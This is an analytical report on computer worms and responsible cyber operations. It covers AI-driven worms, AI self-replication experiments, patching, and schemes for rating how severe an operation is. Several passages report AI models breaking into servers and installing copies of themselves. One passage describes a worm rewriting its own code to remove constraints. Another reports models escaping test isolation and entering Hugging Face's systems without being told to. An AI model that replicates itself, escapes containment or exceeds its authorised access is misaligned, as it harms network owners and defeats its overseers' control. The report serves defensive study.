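The rules of armed conflict do not apply in peacetime. According to Lawfare, members of the United Nations have instead agreed on voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage critical infrastructure. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the German think tank Interface, argues that such frameworks often lack the clarity, practical guidance or enforcement they need. Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, welcomes the attempt to define irresponsible behaviour but doubts that the people who design cyber operations care about norms.

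Britain has made one of the more detailed public promises about how it conducts cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, the country's military and intelligence hacking unit, published its principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Its operations are supposed to be accountable (legal and ethical), precise (well timed and targeted, based on a deep understanding of the environment) and calibrated (staff assess the likely impact, including the risk of escalation). The UK government contrasted this approach with its adversaries' "reckless and indiscriminate" activities. The Record identifies NotPetya and the Exchange hack as the examples the government had in mind.

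Outsiders cannot check whether Britain keeps this promise, because the force generally does not acknowledge its operations. Lawfare claims that the force has never carried out an offensive operation in peacetime, but the force says it conducts cyber operations every day, including against criminals and terrorists. The two may define "offensive" differently.

One of the force's methods is also in tension with strict containment. To respond quickly, it builds reusable "blocks of capability" and adapts them as little as necessary for each operation. These tools can still be targeted precisely if the adaptation includes good target checks. But a general tool is more useful to a thief than one that works against a single target, which is why EternalBlue was dangerous.

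### Can careful engineering make a worm acceptable?

Adams and colleagues argue that the builder of a worm can limit where it goes. They propose that states test their tools on replicas of real networks, set clear boundaries on where worms can go, and keep the ability to stop them at any time. They also recommend building worms that check their surroundings and avoid prohibited targets, which they say makes worms safer and more responsible to use. States should, in their view, record what their operators do so that supervisors can review it. Herpig (2023), in *Active Cyber Defense*, likewise recommends that governments that hack back against attackers design and test their tools meticulously and target them precisely.

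Adams and colleagues base their argument partly on diplomacy. They expect states to keep hacking one another, so they think rivals are more likely to accept limits on careless methods than a ban on whole categories of operation. Such limits are also easier to verify than promises about intentions, because investigators can often recover malware and see whether its developers tried to contain it.

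The opposing view has a long history in debates about whether anyone could safely release a "good" virus, such as one that repairs computers. Cobb and Lee (2014), in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, apply the old objections to malware that governments consider justified. For worms, the most serious objection is that nobody can test them on the networks they will reach. Even after testing the code thoroughly, a builder may not know how an unrelated company has connected its offices.

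A test can mislead a worm's builder. NotPetya started slowly in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, so a builder who relied on that result would have expected to have time to use a kill switch, but at Maersk there was almost none.

Making a worm more sophisticated also adds code that can fail. In both the Morris worm and Stuxnet, some of the features meant to limit copying failed.

Engineered limits work best when the target is technically unique, as at Natanz, because the payload can then stay harmless on other computers even if the worm spreads much further than planned. They work badly when the target is a country's economy, because its computers resemble those everywhere else. Even Raymond and colleagues, who are optimistic about controlling malware, list a ban on self-replication among the ways to prevent unintended infections.

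Instead of using malware that spreads itself, attackers can often enter a network, examine it and choose which machines to damage, as Russian hackers did with Ukraine's electricity distributors in 2015. A worm is most useful when they cannot connect to the target, as with the isolated centrifuges at Natanz. But nobody can send a worm on such a network a command to stop, so its builder must write any limits into the code beforehand.

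## How does AI change the spread of a worm?

An AI-driven worm can look for a different weakness on each machine, so patching one flaw doesn't stop it. The ones researchers have built so far spread much more slowly than WannaCry, and they ran on networks with planted flaws and no defences. AI can also help people write an ordinary, fast worm. For now that is probably the greater danger, because a fast worm leaves defenders almost no time to react.

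### What changes in the epidemic model

A conventional worm carries only the exploits its author chose before releasing it. WannaCry relied on EternalBlue, so it could not break into a computer that had Microsoft's March 2017 patch. An AI-driven worm uses a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to examine each machine, choose a weakness and write the attack while the worm is running. If the attack fails, the model can try something else.

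In the basic epidemic model, a worm's growth depends on how fast each copy searches for targets and how many machines are vulnerable. AI makes more machines vulnerable, because the worm can infect any machine with a weakness that the AI can exploit. Some of these weaknesses, such as an unchanged factory password, have no patch. But AI also slows the search, because working out each attack takes time.

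A single patch also protects fewer computers when a worm can exploit many weaknesses. Suppose 20 weaknesses each affect 5 percent of computers, independently of one another. A worm that exploits only one of them can infect 5 percent of computers, and fixing that weakness everywhere stops it. A worm that can exploit any of the 20 can infect 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20), and fixing one weakness everywhere lowers that only to 62 percent. Real weaknesses tend to cluster on badly maintained computers, so the worm could infect fewer computers than this, but a single patch would help even less.

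Cleaning an infected machine is also less effective. WannaCry could not return to a computer once its owner had patched it, but an AI-driven worm might find another way in.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls such worms a fundamentally new threat and says that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has always been enough to interrupt it. NotPetya was already an exception because it used stolen passwords to enter fully patched machines, though only in the ways its developers had programmed.

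### A worm that chose its own attacks

Guan's team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The model was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time, with no human guiding it.

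On average, the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and left working copies of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure comes from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified. The worm took control of 70 percent of all the machines.

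Only 44 percent of attempts gave the worm control of the target. Most failures came from mistakes the model made in the attack code. After a failure, the worm tried again, often from another infected machine. If attempts were independent, four would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts on some machines failed repeatedly, which is partly why the spread slowed towards the end.

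Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, using public information that it could look up as it ran. That information included instructions for exploiting two of the flaws. The result therefore shows that a small model can quickly use published attacks, but not that it can discover new flaws. Even so, WannaCry's creators needed four weeks to turn a leaked exploit into an attack, and a worm that can look up new exploits could be much quicker.

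The AI worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one new machine every seven hours. WannaCry spread about 1,500 times as fast in laboratory tests by Nguyen's team, infecting 50 machines in 14 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. The comparison is rough because every machine in the WannaCry test had the one flaw that WannaCry could exploit. Guan and colleagues attribute the AI worm's slowness to the hundreds of requests to the language model that each target required, and they expect the delay to shrink as models and chips improve.

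Infections also grew linearly at first, not exponentially. Growth is exponential only if each new copy adds to the worm's ability to attack. Copies on ordinary machines had to send their requests to GPUs elsewhere, so the number of copies could rise faster than the computing power behind them. That may explain the linear growth, although 33 machines are too few to show exponential growth for long.

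In the main experiment, the researchers supplied this computing power from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts to take over a machine with a GPU and set up its own language model there. The researchers therefore demonstrated the parts of a self-sustaining worm, but did not show one running for a week on stolen computing power.

The worm changed its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers therefore kept their safety controls outside the machines it could enter. Someone who released such a worm on real networks could not do that, and the AI might remove an expiry date or a target check from its code.

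### Copying the AI itself

An AI-driven worm can survive without its creator's servers only if it installs a working language model on some of the machines it infects. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested whether models could do this. They told each model to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment did not measure whether they would choose to replicate.

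| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Not given | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Not given | 33% | 27% |

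The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their developers keep the files private. They installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

Air and colleagues emphasise the success rates that exclude refusals. That is reasonable for open-weight models, since an attacker who runs the model on his own computer can get around its refusals. For models that a company runs on its own servers, refusals are a real but imperfect obstacle, and counting them cuts GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half. Claude's results improved greatly within nine months, with or without refusals counted.

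In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached a server in India. Each server had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each on average.

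That was much faster than the worm in Toronto, but the task was easier. The model never had to search for a target, because the researchers had configured every server so that the same name always led to the next one. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The targets differed at each step, so it is unclear whether the later copies were less capable.

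### Could a worm run on cheap devices?

High-end GPUs are expensive and often closely watched, which would limit where an AI-driven worm could run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether such a worm could use cheap household devices instead. It concludes that small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman both work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

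*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that split a model with 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, across 15 TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. If planning one attack took 100,000 tokens, the boxes would need about three days.

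In another experiment, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman extended past trends to estimate that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

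The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports two limits that the researchers themselves stated. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound. The model directing the attack ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to hold it.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs and that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. He is right that no model copied itself from one cheap device to another and then continued from there. But the experiments do show that such devices can run a useful model and that a stronger model can carry out those steps. It is uncertain how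 soon a model small enough for cheap devices will be able to do the same, and a trend line is weak evidence for a date only months away.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, a worm that started on one device would need about two months to infect two million. At the doubling time of 1.2 hours that Halstead and Righetti assumed for WannaCry, it would need about 25 hours.

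Kimwolf is an existing network of roughly two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that such a network would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. An attacker would therefore need about 50,000 infected devices to match one chip. The worm would be hard to eradicate because no company could switch it off centrally, but for a long time its AI model could do only limited reasoning.

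### How much would real defences matter?

Every machine in Guan's experiment had at least one planted flaw. On a well-run network, most machines would have no weakness that a small model could exploit, and the worm would waste much of its time on them. WannaCry could test its one exploit in seconds, but an AI looking for any weakness has no obvious point at which to give up. If one machine in 20 were vulnerable and the worm spent seven hours on each machine, it would infect a new one about every six days.

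Defenders can also notice a worm's failed attacks. Guan's network had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and no tools to detect suspicious behaviour, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the worm could survive active monitoring. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, made the same objection to Palisade's planted flaws. As far as he knew, nobody had yet released malware that copied itself with its own language model outside a laboratory.

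The size of the model is another obstacle. Palisade's larger model had a file of about 119 gigabytes, according to an outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Experts told Live Science that such transfers would stand out on a monitored company network. Household devices rarely send each other large files, so internet providers could detect the traffic and cut off infected customers.

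This objection is weaker for a worm like Guan's, which needs the model on only a few machines with GPUs and can send them small requests from the rest. Some of Palisade's agents also downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the previous victim, and such a download would look more like ordinary use.

Guan's team also made their worm unrealistically easy to detect. They deliberately built it not to hide its traffic or erase its traces, and a real attacker would try to do both. Nobody has tested a concealed AI-driven worm against competent defenders, so the net effect is unknown. But defenders with five days to respond are in a far better position than Maersk's staff, who had seven minutes. Networks that nobody monitors, such as those in homes and small businesses, are probably most at risk.

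### AI as the author of a fast worm

AI could make a worm more likely without being part of it. It could help a person find a flaw and write the exploit, and the finished worm could then spread as quickly as WannaCry without using a language model. Halstead and Righetti, who studied this risk, think the main obstacle is developing what they call an elite exploit, one that spreads without anyone clicking, gives the attacker extensive control and works against widely used software, as EternalBlue did.

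Halstead and Righetti believe that many people would release destructive worms if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security later made this too difficult for most of them, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. If AI made such attacks easier again, the number of possible attackers would rise sharply.

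To estimate how much this would matter, they and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents first assumed that AI would not improve further. They then assumed that access to the best AI models would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

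Under the second assumption, the median expert's probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 rose from about 12 percent to 41 percent, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5 percent to 15 percent. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to have cost that much, which gives a historical rate of about 6 percent a year. The superforecasters' starting point is closer to this rate than the experts'.

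Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably. Halstead and Righetti report that experts and superforecasters broadly agreed with each other and with them on the size of the risk. But they had given the respondents an earlier version of their analysis, and the agreement is weak confirmation if the respondents relied on it. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are.

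In the survey, median expected damage from all worms in 2026 also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These totals are less reliable than the probabilities, because the same kind of question gave implausibly high answers when respondents assumed no progress in AI. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major attack, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The most useful result is the roughly threefold increase in risk, which depends less on the starting point.

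All these figures depend on AI reaching the assumed level. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. During the survey, the best models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits for them. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing them. When Halstead and Righetti published their study, nobody had publicly released a version without strong safeguards, so they did not think AI had reached the assumed level. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

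### Who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders?

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for weaknesses, and they have permission to do it openly. Software makers can also find and fix flaws before they sell a product, so customers don't have to patch them. These advantages are substantial, but they help less with software already in use. In 2017 a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited was available well before WannaCry struck, but most of the infected devices in the English health service did not have it.

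Vuong's team cites an average of 38 days for organisations to patch critical flaws. If organisations patch at a constant rate, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/38). The table shows when faster patching would help by comparing this share with what it would be if AI halved the average to 19 days.

| Time of attack | Still vulnerable, 38-day average | Still vulnerable, 19-day average |
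|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the patch | 97% | 95% |
| 7 days | 83% | 69% |
| 59 days (WannaCry) | 21% | 4% |
| 105 days (NotPetya) | 6% | 0.4% |

Patching twice as fast would have cut the number of machines vulnerable on the day of WannaCry by about four-fifths, but it would hardly reduce the number vulnerable the day after a patch comes out. The real shares of vulnerable machines in 2017 were probably higher than these estimates, since some organisations never install updates, but faster patching would still help much more against the later attack. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm could start using a newly published flaw within hours. Attackers would gain if AI cut their preparation from weeks to hours but only halved the time defenders need.

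An AI-driven worm spreads slowly, which offsets part of that gain because owners can keep patching in the meantime. They would not have that time against a fast conventional worm written with AI's help. If it used a flaw the software maker did not know about, there would be no patch to install either.

One proposal is to let trusted defenders use a powerful model for four months before its developer releases its weights publicly. The median expert and the median superforecaster in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought this would reduce the risk, and so would keeping models private with safeguards. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Four months is about three times the average patching time, but defenders would first have to find the flaws and write the patches. Some respondents also argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. They expected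 safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers.

AI could also speed up patching. Organisations delay updates partly because a faulty one can stop their systems from working, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Guan and colleagues recommend automating the checks on whether a patch works, which would let administrators install it sooner with less risk. But each additional flaw AI finds means another patch to install, and some old equipment cannot be updated.

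Other defences work even when nobody knows which flaw the worm will use. After NotPetya, former Maersk staff recommended dividing networks and controlling administrator accounts more tightly. Guan and colleagues also recommend checking every request for access, even inside the company, so that getting into one machine does not give access to the rest. AI strengthens the case for such measures, because a company can no longer assume it knows which weakness an attacker will try.

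## How could an AI-driven operation be rated when its effects depend on the network it meets?

Nobody can predict how much damage a self-spreading operation will do on networks that nobody has examined, and letting an AI choose the steps makes this harder. But people can rate the operation's design by whether it copies itself, what limits its spread and who can stop it. A strict rating of this kind would have flagged both WannaCry and NotPetya the day before each was released, but it would also have passed some very costly attacks that did not spread by themselves.

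### What a rating is for

A commander may need a rating to decide whether to authorise an operation. Legislators and AI companies need one to decide when extra safety duties begin. Governments that want to limit each other's weapons need a quantity that both sides can measure.

Yield can serve all of these purposes for explosives. Engineers state a nuclear bomb's yield in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful produces that pressure twice as far away and covers four times the area. A planner can calculate that distance without knowing the target.

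A nuclear weapon's yield is useful because it describes the weapon separately from the target, but it does not predict deaths. The Nagasaki bomb, at about 21 kilotons, was more powerful than the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb but killed roughly half as many people, partly because hills shielded some of the city.

It also gave negotiators a quantity they could limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons or less. Each could estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, but they argued for years over how accurate the estimates were. The treaty took effect only in 1990.

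A worm has measurable properties too, such as how many addresses each copy tries per second and which versions of Windows it can infect. But a bomb releases a fixed amount of energy, while a worm gets most of its power from the machines it infects, because each one searches for more. The network therefore determines how powerful the worm becomes, as well as what it hits. In the model of WannaCry without a kill switch, patching half the machines cut infections after 12 hours by about 95 percent, because the patched machines could not help spread the worm.

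### Severity measured afterwards

One way to handle this problem is to rate an operation after measuring its damage. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that the insurance industry set up, has rated cyber incidents this way since February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* describes the CMC's five categories, which run from less than £100 million of damage to more than £5 billion. The category also depends on how many people the incident affects, according to Leiserson's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025).

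The centre aims to report within 30 days and counts only immediate financial losses, not later costs such as lawsuits. Its analysts build upper and lower estimates from surveys of businesses and data on cancelled flights, data-centre outages and postponed hospital treatment. A committee of experts then chooses the category. The centre tried the method on three earlier incidents before issuing two official ratings in 2025.

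| Incident | Rating | Loss and reach in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| MOVEit data theft, 2023 | Bottom of the scale (trial) | Almost no economic loss |
| Synnovis, a blood-testing laboratory, 2024 | Category 2 (trial) | £100 million to £1 billion; less than 0.1% of the population |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Category 3 (trial) | Many businesses, with a smaller loss at each |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, two retailers, 2025 | Category 2 | £270 million to £440 million, mostly at the two companies and their partners |
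| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Category 3 | About £1.9 billion; more than 5,000 organisations |

In the trial ratings, publicity was a poor guide to cost. The MOVEit theft exposed personal data about some 64 million people and made headlines around the world, but it hardly affected the British economy. The retail attacks cost far more but received only a Category 2 rating because their effects were "narrow and deep", the centre said in ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare*.

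The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for weeks. Most of the loss came from lost production at the company and its suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The centre estimated the loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that it could rise if the attack had damaged factory control systems (Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, thought the true cost might be many times higher, since rivals could exploit any stolen trade secrets for years. He gave no figure, and insurers would have little use for a scale if they had to wait years for a rating that included such losses.

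Insurers could avoid disputes like Merck's by writing policies that exclude certain categories, such as Category 5, so that nobody would have to prove which government was responsible. Leiserson suggests that governments could also use a rating to decide when to release emergency aid. The United States has a fund for responding to serious cyber incidents but has never spent it, partly because officials find it hard to judge whether an incident qualifies.

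The centre calls its system a hurricane scale, but meteorologists base a hurricane's category on its wind speed, which they can measure while the storm is still at sea. The CMC's categories depend on damage, so nobody can use them to decide whether to release a worm. Ciaran Martin, who leads the centre's expert committee, has predicted that an attack by Volt Typhoon would be a Category 5 event (Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*). Volt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that has been gaining access to infrastructure in the United States and Asia in preparation for possible attacks. Martin's prediction is an ordinary forecast, even though it uses the scale's categories.

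A rating on a national scale also depends on where the damage falls. NotPetya cost two British companies, Reckitt Benckiser and WPP, about £100 million together, which is on the boundary between Categories 1 and 2, and some of that loss occurred abroad. On a worldwide scale with the same thresholds, a loss of $10 billion would put NotPetya in Category 5.

### Thresholds in money or lives

Laws meant to prevent damage have to apply before it happens, so legislators have set thresholds for harm that a company could foresee. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

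The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing these risks.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). An earlier version had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

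It is unclear which losses count towards the $1 billion limit. Both laws include intangible property, so destroyed data probably qualifies, but lost sales may not. Repairs and other extra costs made up about 41 percent of the NotPetya losses at Merck, Mondelez and Nuance. If only that share counted, NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in losses would fall to about $4 billion, still over the limit. WannaCry's $1 billion to $4 billion would fall to between $0.4 billion and $1.6 billion, which could be above or below the limit.

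The definition has a larger gap when people use AI to write an ordinary worm. Suppose a hacker asks a model to develop an exploit, builds a worm around it and releases the worm himself. On a plain reading, the definition does not cover this case, however much damage the worm does, because the model has not attacked anyone without human oversight or escaped anyone's control. Yet the California legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among its reasons for passing the law.

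Small models also fall outside both laws, which apply only to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. By a common approximation, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that copied itself from server to server in Palisade's demonstration, would need more than 600 trillion tokens for the laws to cover it, and developers typically use tens of trillions. California acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

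Both laws also exempt lawful activity by the US federal government, so they place no limit on an American agency's own cyber operations.

AI companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to track abilities that create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of it to the company's legal duties and defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording.

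OpenAI's most serious cybersecurity threshold describes an ability rather than an amount of damage. In September 2026 the company decided that a model called Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI can test for this ability before releasing a model and without naming a victim, so the threshold is closer to yield than a damage figure is. But the threshold applies to a model rather than an operation. A software company could use the same ability to repair its products, and an attacker could use it to build a worm or to break carefully into one company.

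### Expected loss as a range

A reviewer can also estimate several possible losses and give each a probability. Halstead and Righetti do this for AI models that could help people build worms. They combine estimates of how many people would be willing to release a destructive worm, how many would be capable of it and how much damage they would do. They give 90 percent ranges and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides. They also advise developers setting thresholds to count expected costs over only about 6 to 12 months, presumably because rivals would soon release similar models anyway.

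SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built comparable models for nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm they cause.

The same method could rate a single operation. The figures below are invented to show how it would work.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
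| The worm hardly spreads | $10 million | 60% | $6 million |
| It disrupts several countries | $1 billion | 30% | $300 million |
| It does as much damage as NotPetya | $10 billion | 9% | $900 million |
| It spreads almost without limit | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |

The expected loss is about $2.2 billion, and nearly half of it comes from the outcome with a 1 percent chance. If the reviewer lowers that chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $1.3 billion, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the two probabilities. The chance of losing at least $1 billion barely changes, from 40 to 39 percent. A rule such as "no more than a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage" would therefore be less sensitive to that choice than a limit on the expected loss, but it would not limit how far above $1 billion the loss could go.

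Estimates like these require people to state their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But a commander who wants approval can choose favourable assumptions, and a single release will not prove him wrong. If he predicts a 5 percent chance of disaster and disaster follows, he can say he was unlucky. Checking whether his predictions are sound would take dozens of releases.

### Rating the design

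A reviewer can learn some things about an operation by reading its code, without forecasting its effects. These include whether the operation copies itself or a person approves each new target, what limits its spread, whether somebody can stop it, and whether the order to stop would arrive in time.

A rating should give the most weight to limits that hold on every network, such as a countdown that caps the number of infections at 40. Such a cap is a worm's closest equivalent to a bomb's yield, although neither measures what is within range. If a worm is instead restricted to local networks, the maximum number of infections is unknown until somebody has mapped those networks.

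### The two worms on the day before release

A fair comparison of these ratings uses only what a reviewer could have known on 11 May 2017 for WannaCry and on 26 June 2017 for NotPetya, assuming the reviewer had the code and knew how the attackers would deliver it. Neither worm involved AI, so the comparison takes only the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from the American laws.

| Rating | WannaCry | NotPetya |
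|---|---|---|
| Severity measured afterwards | No rating yet, so no alarm | No rating yet, so no alarm |
| Harm threshold | Alarm, unless the reviewer trusted most owners to have installed the patch | Pass if the reviewer expected it to stay in Ukraine, otherwise alarm |
| Expected loss | Alarm if the rule covers unlikely outcomes, possible pass if it covers only the most likely one | Depends on the same assumption about Ukraine |
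| Design | Alarm | Alarm under a strict rule, pass if local-only spread counts as an adequate limit |

Past incidents would have misled a reviewer trying to rate NotPetya in advance. The attackers had delivered XData through the same tax software in May, and it had only 134 victims, so the reviewer would have expected a small, local incident.

The harm threshold works fairly well for WannaCry. Some 400 million computers ran versions of Windows old enough to be at risk. Even at $200 per machine, infecting 5 million of them, or just over 1 percent, would cost $1 billion. Many hospitals used those versions, so more than 50 serious injuries were also foreseeable.

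A reviewer who exactly predicted Ukraine's reported loss of about $560 million, but assumed that NotPetya would stay there, would have wrongly placed the total damage below the $1 billion threshold. The expected-loss method has the same weakness, because a reviewer who never considers Maersk's internal network will not assign a probability to its failure.

The design rating needs less information. A reviewer reading WannaCry's code would have seen that it copied itself, searched the whole internet and had no limit on its spread. The reviewer would also have found the web address that later stopped the worm, but should not have counted it as a dependable control because the attackers had not registered it.

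NotPetya is harder to judge because its spread was limited to internal networks. A lenient reviewer could have approved it for that reason. A strict reviewer would have looked for a limit that held on any network, or a way to stop every copy, and found neither.

A rule for flagging dangerous operations is useful only if it does not also flag nearly every other operation. The strict rule would have rejected Stuxnet, which did little collateral damage, and passed the attack on Viasat, which did a good deal without a worm. The Jaguar Land Rover attack also did not use self-propagating malware, as the centre's chief executive, Will Mayes, pointed out, yet it was the costliest cyber incident in British history. The rule therefore detects the risk that attackers will lose control of what they release, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they will do.

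### When an AI agent chooses its own steps

WannaCry ran the same instructions on every machine, so a reviewer could at least read them. An AI agent, a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, may behave differently each time it runs. The obvious way to rate an agent is to test it on a sample network.

In the Toronto experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 out of 33 machines over 15 runs, with a spread of 3.9. If that spread is the standard deviation, the standard error is 3.9/√15, or about one machine, so the test probably establishes the true average for that network to within two machines.

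That precision applies only to the network in the test. A real company has different software, passwords and connections, and its staff may notice the attack. Running the experiment another 15 times on the same machines would not show how these differences change the result. Testers would need many different networks, including some that cross borders and some with active defenders. Guan's team plans to publish its test environment, which would help others build such networks.

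Testing whether an agent obeys its limits is harder, because serious violations may be rare. An agent that stays within its limits in 300 independent tests could still have a true violation rate as high as 1 percent, since an agent with that rate has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of passing them all. At that rate, an agent that entered 500 organisations would break its limits in five of them on average. This assumes that the real networks resemble the test networks and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

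Tests of an AI's hacking ability can themselves get out of control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around the controls isolating them during such tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the incident does not show how its released products would behave. But a reviewer would have wrongly recorded the tests as confined to an isolated environment.

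A damage threshold can miss this kind of warning. California requires developers to report catastrophic harm, as well as any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's files that injures or kills someone. If an agent breaks into another company without hurting anyone or causing catastrophic harm, the developer must report it only if the agent deceived the developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. A dangerous escape that involved no deception might not have to be reported.

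A design rating can remain valid as an agent's behaviour changes only if it is based on limits that the agent cannot alter. Guan's team enforced its limits through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The worm was inside those machines and could not reach the hypervisor from there.

An operation on real networks has no hypervisor to contain it, and the nearest substitute is the server that runs the language model. If an agent has to send every request to a server its operator controls, the operator can refuse requests about unapproved targets or cut the agent off. The operator loses that power if the agent installs a model on a machine it has taken over. Guan and colleagues point out that once several machines run their own copies of the model, nobody can stop the worm from a single place.

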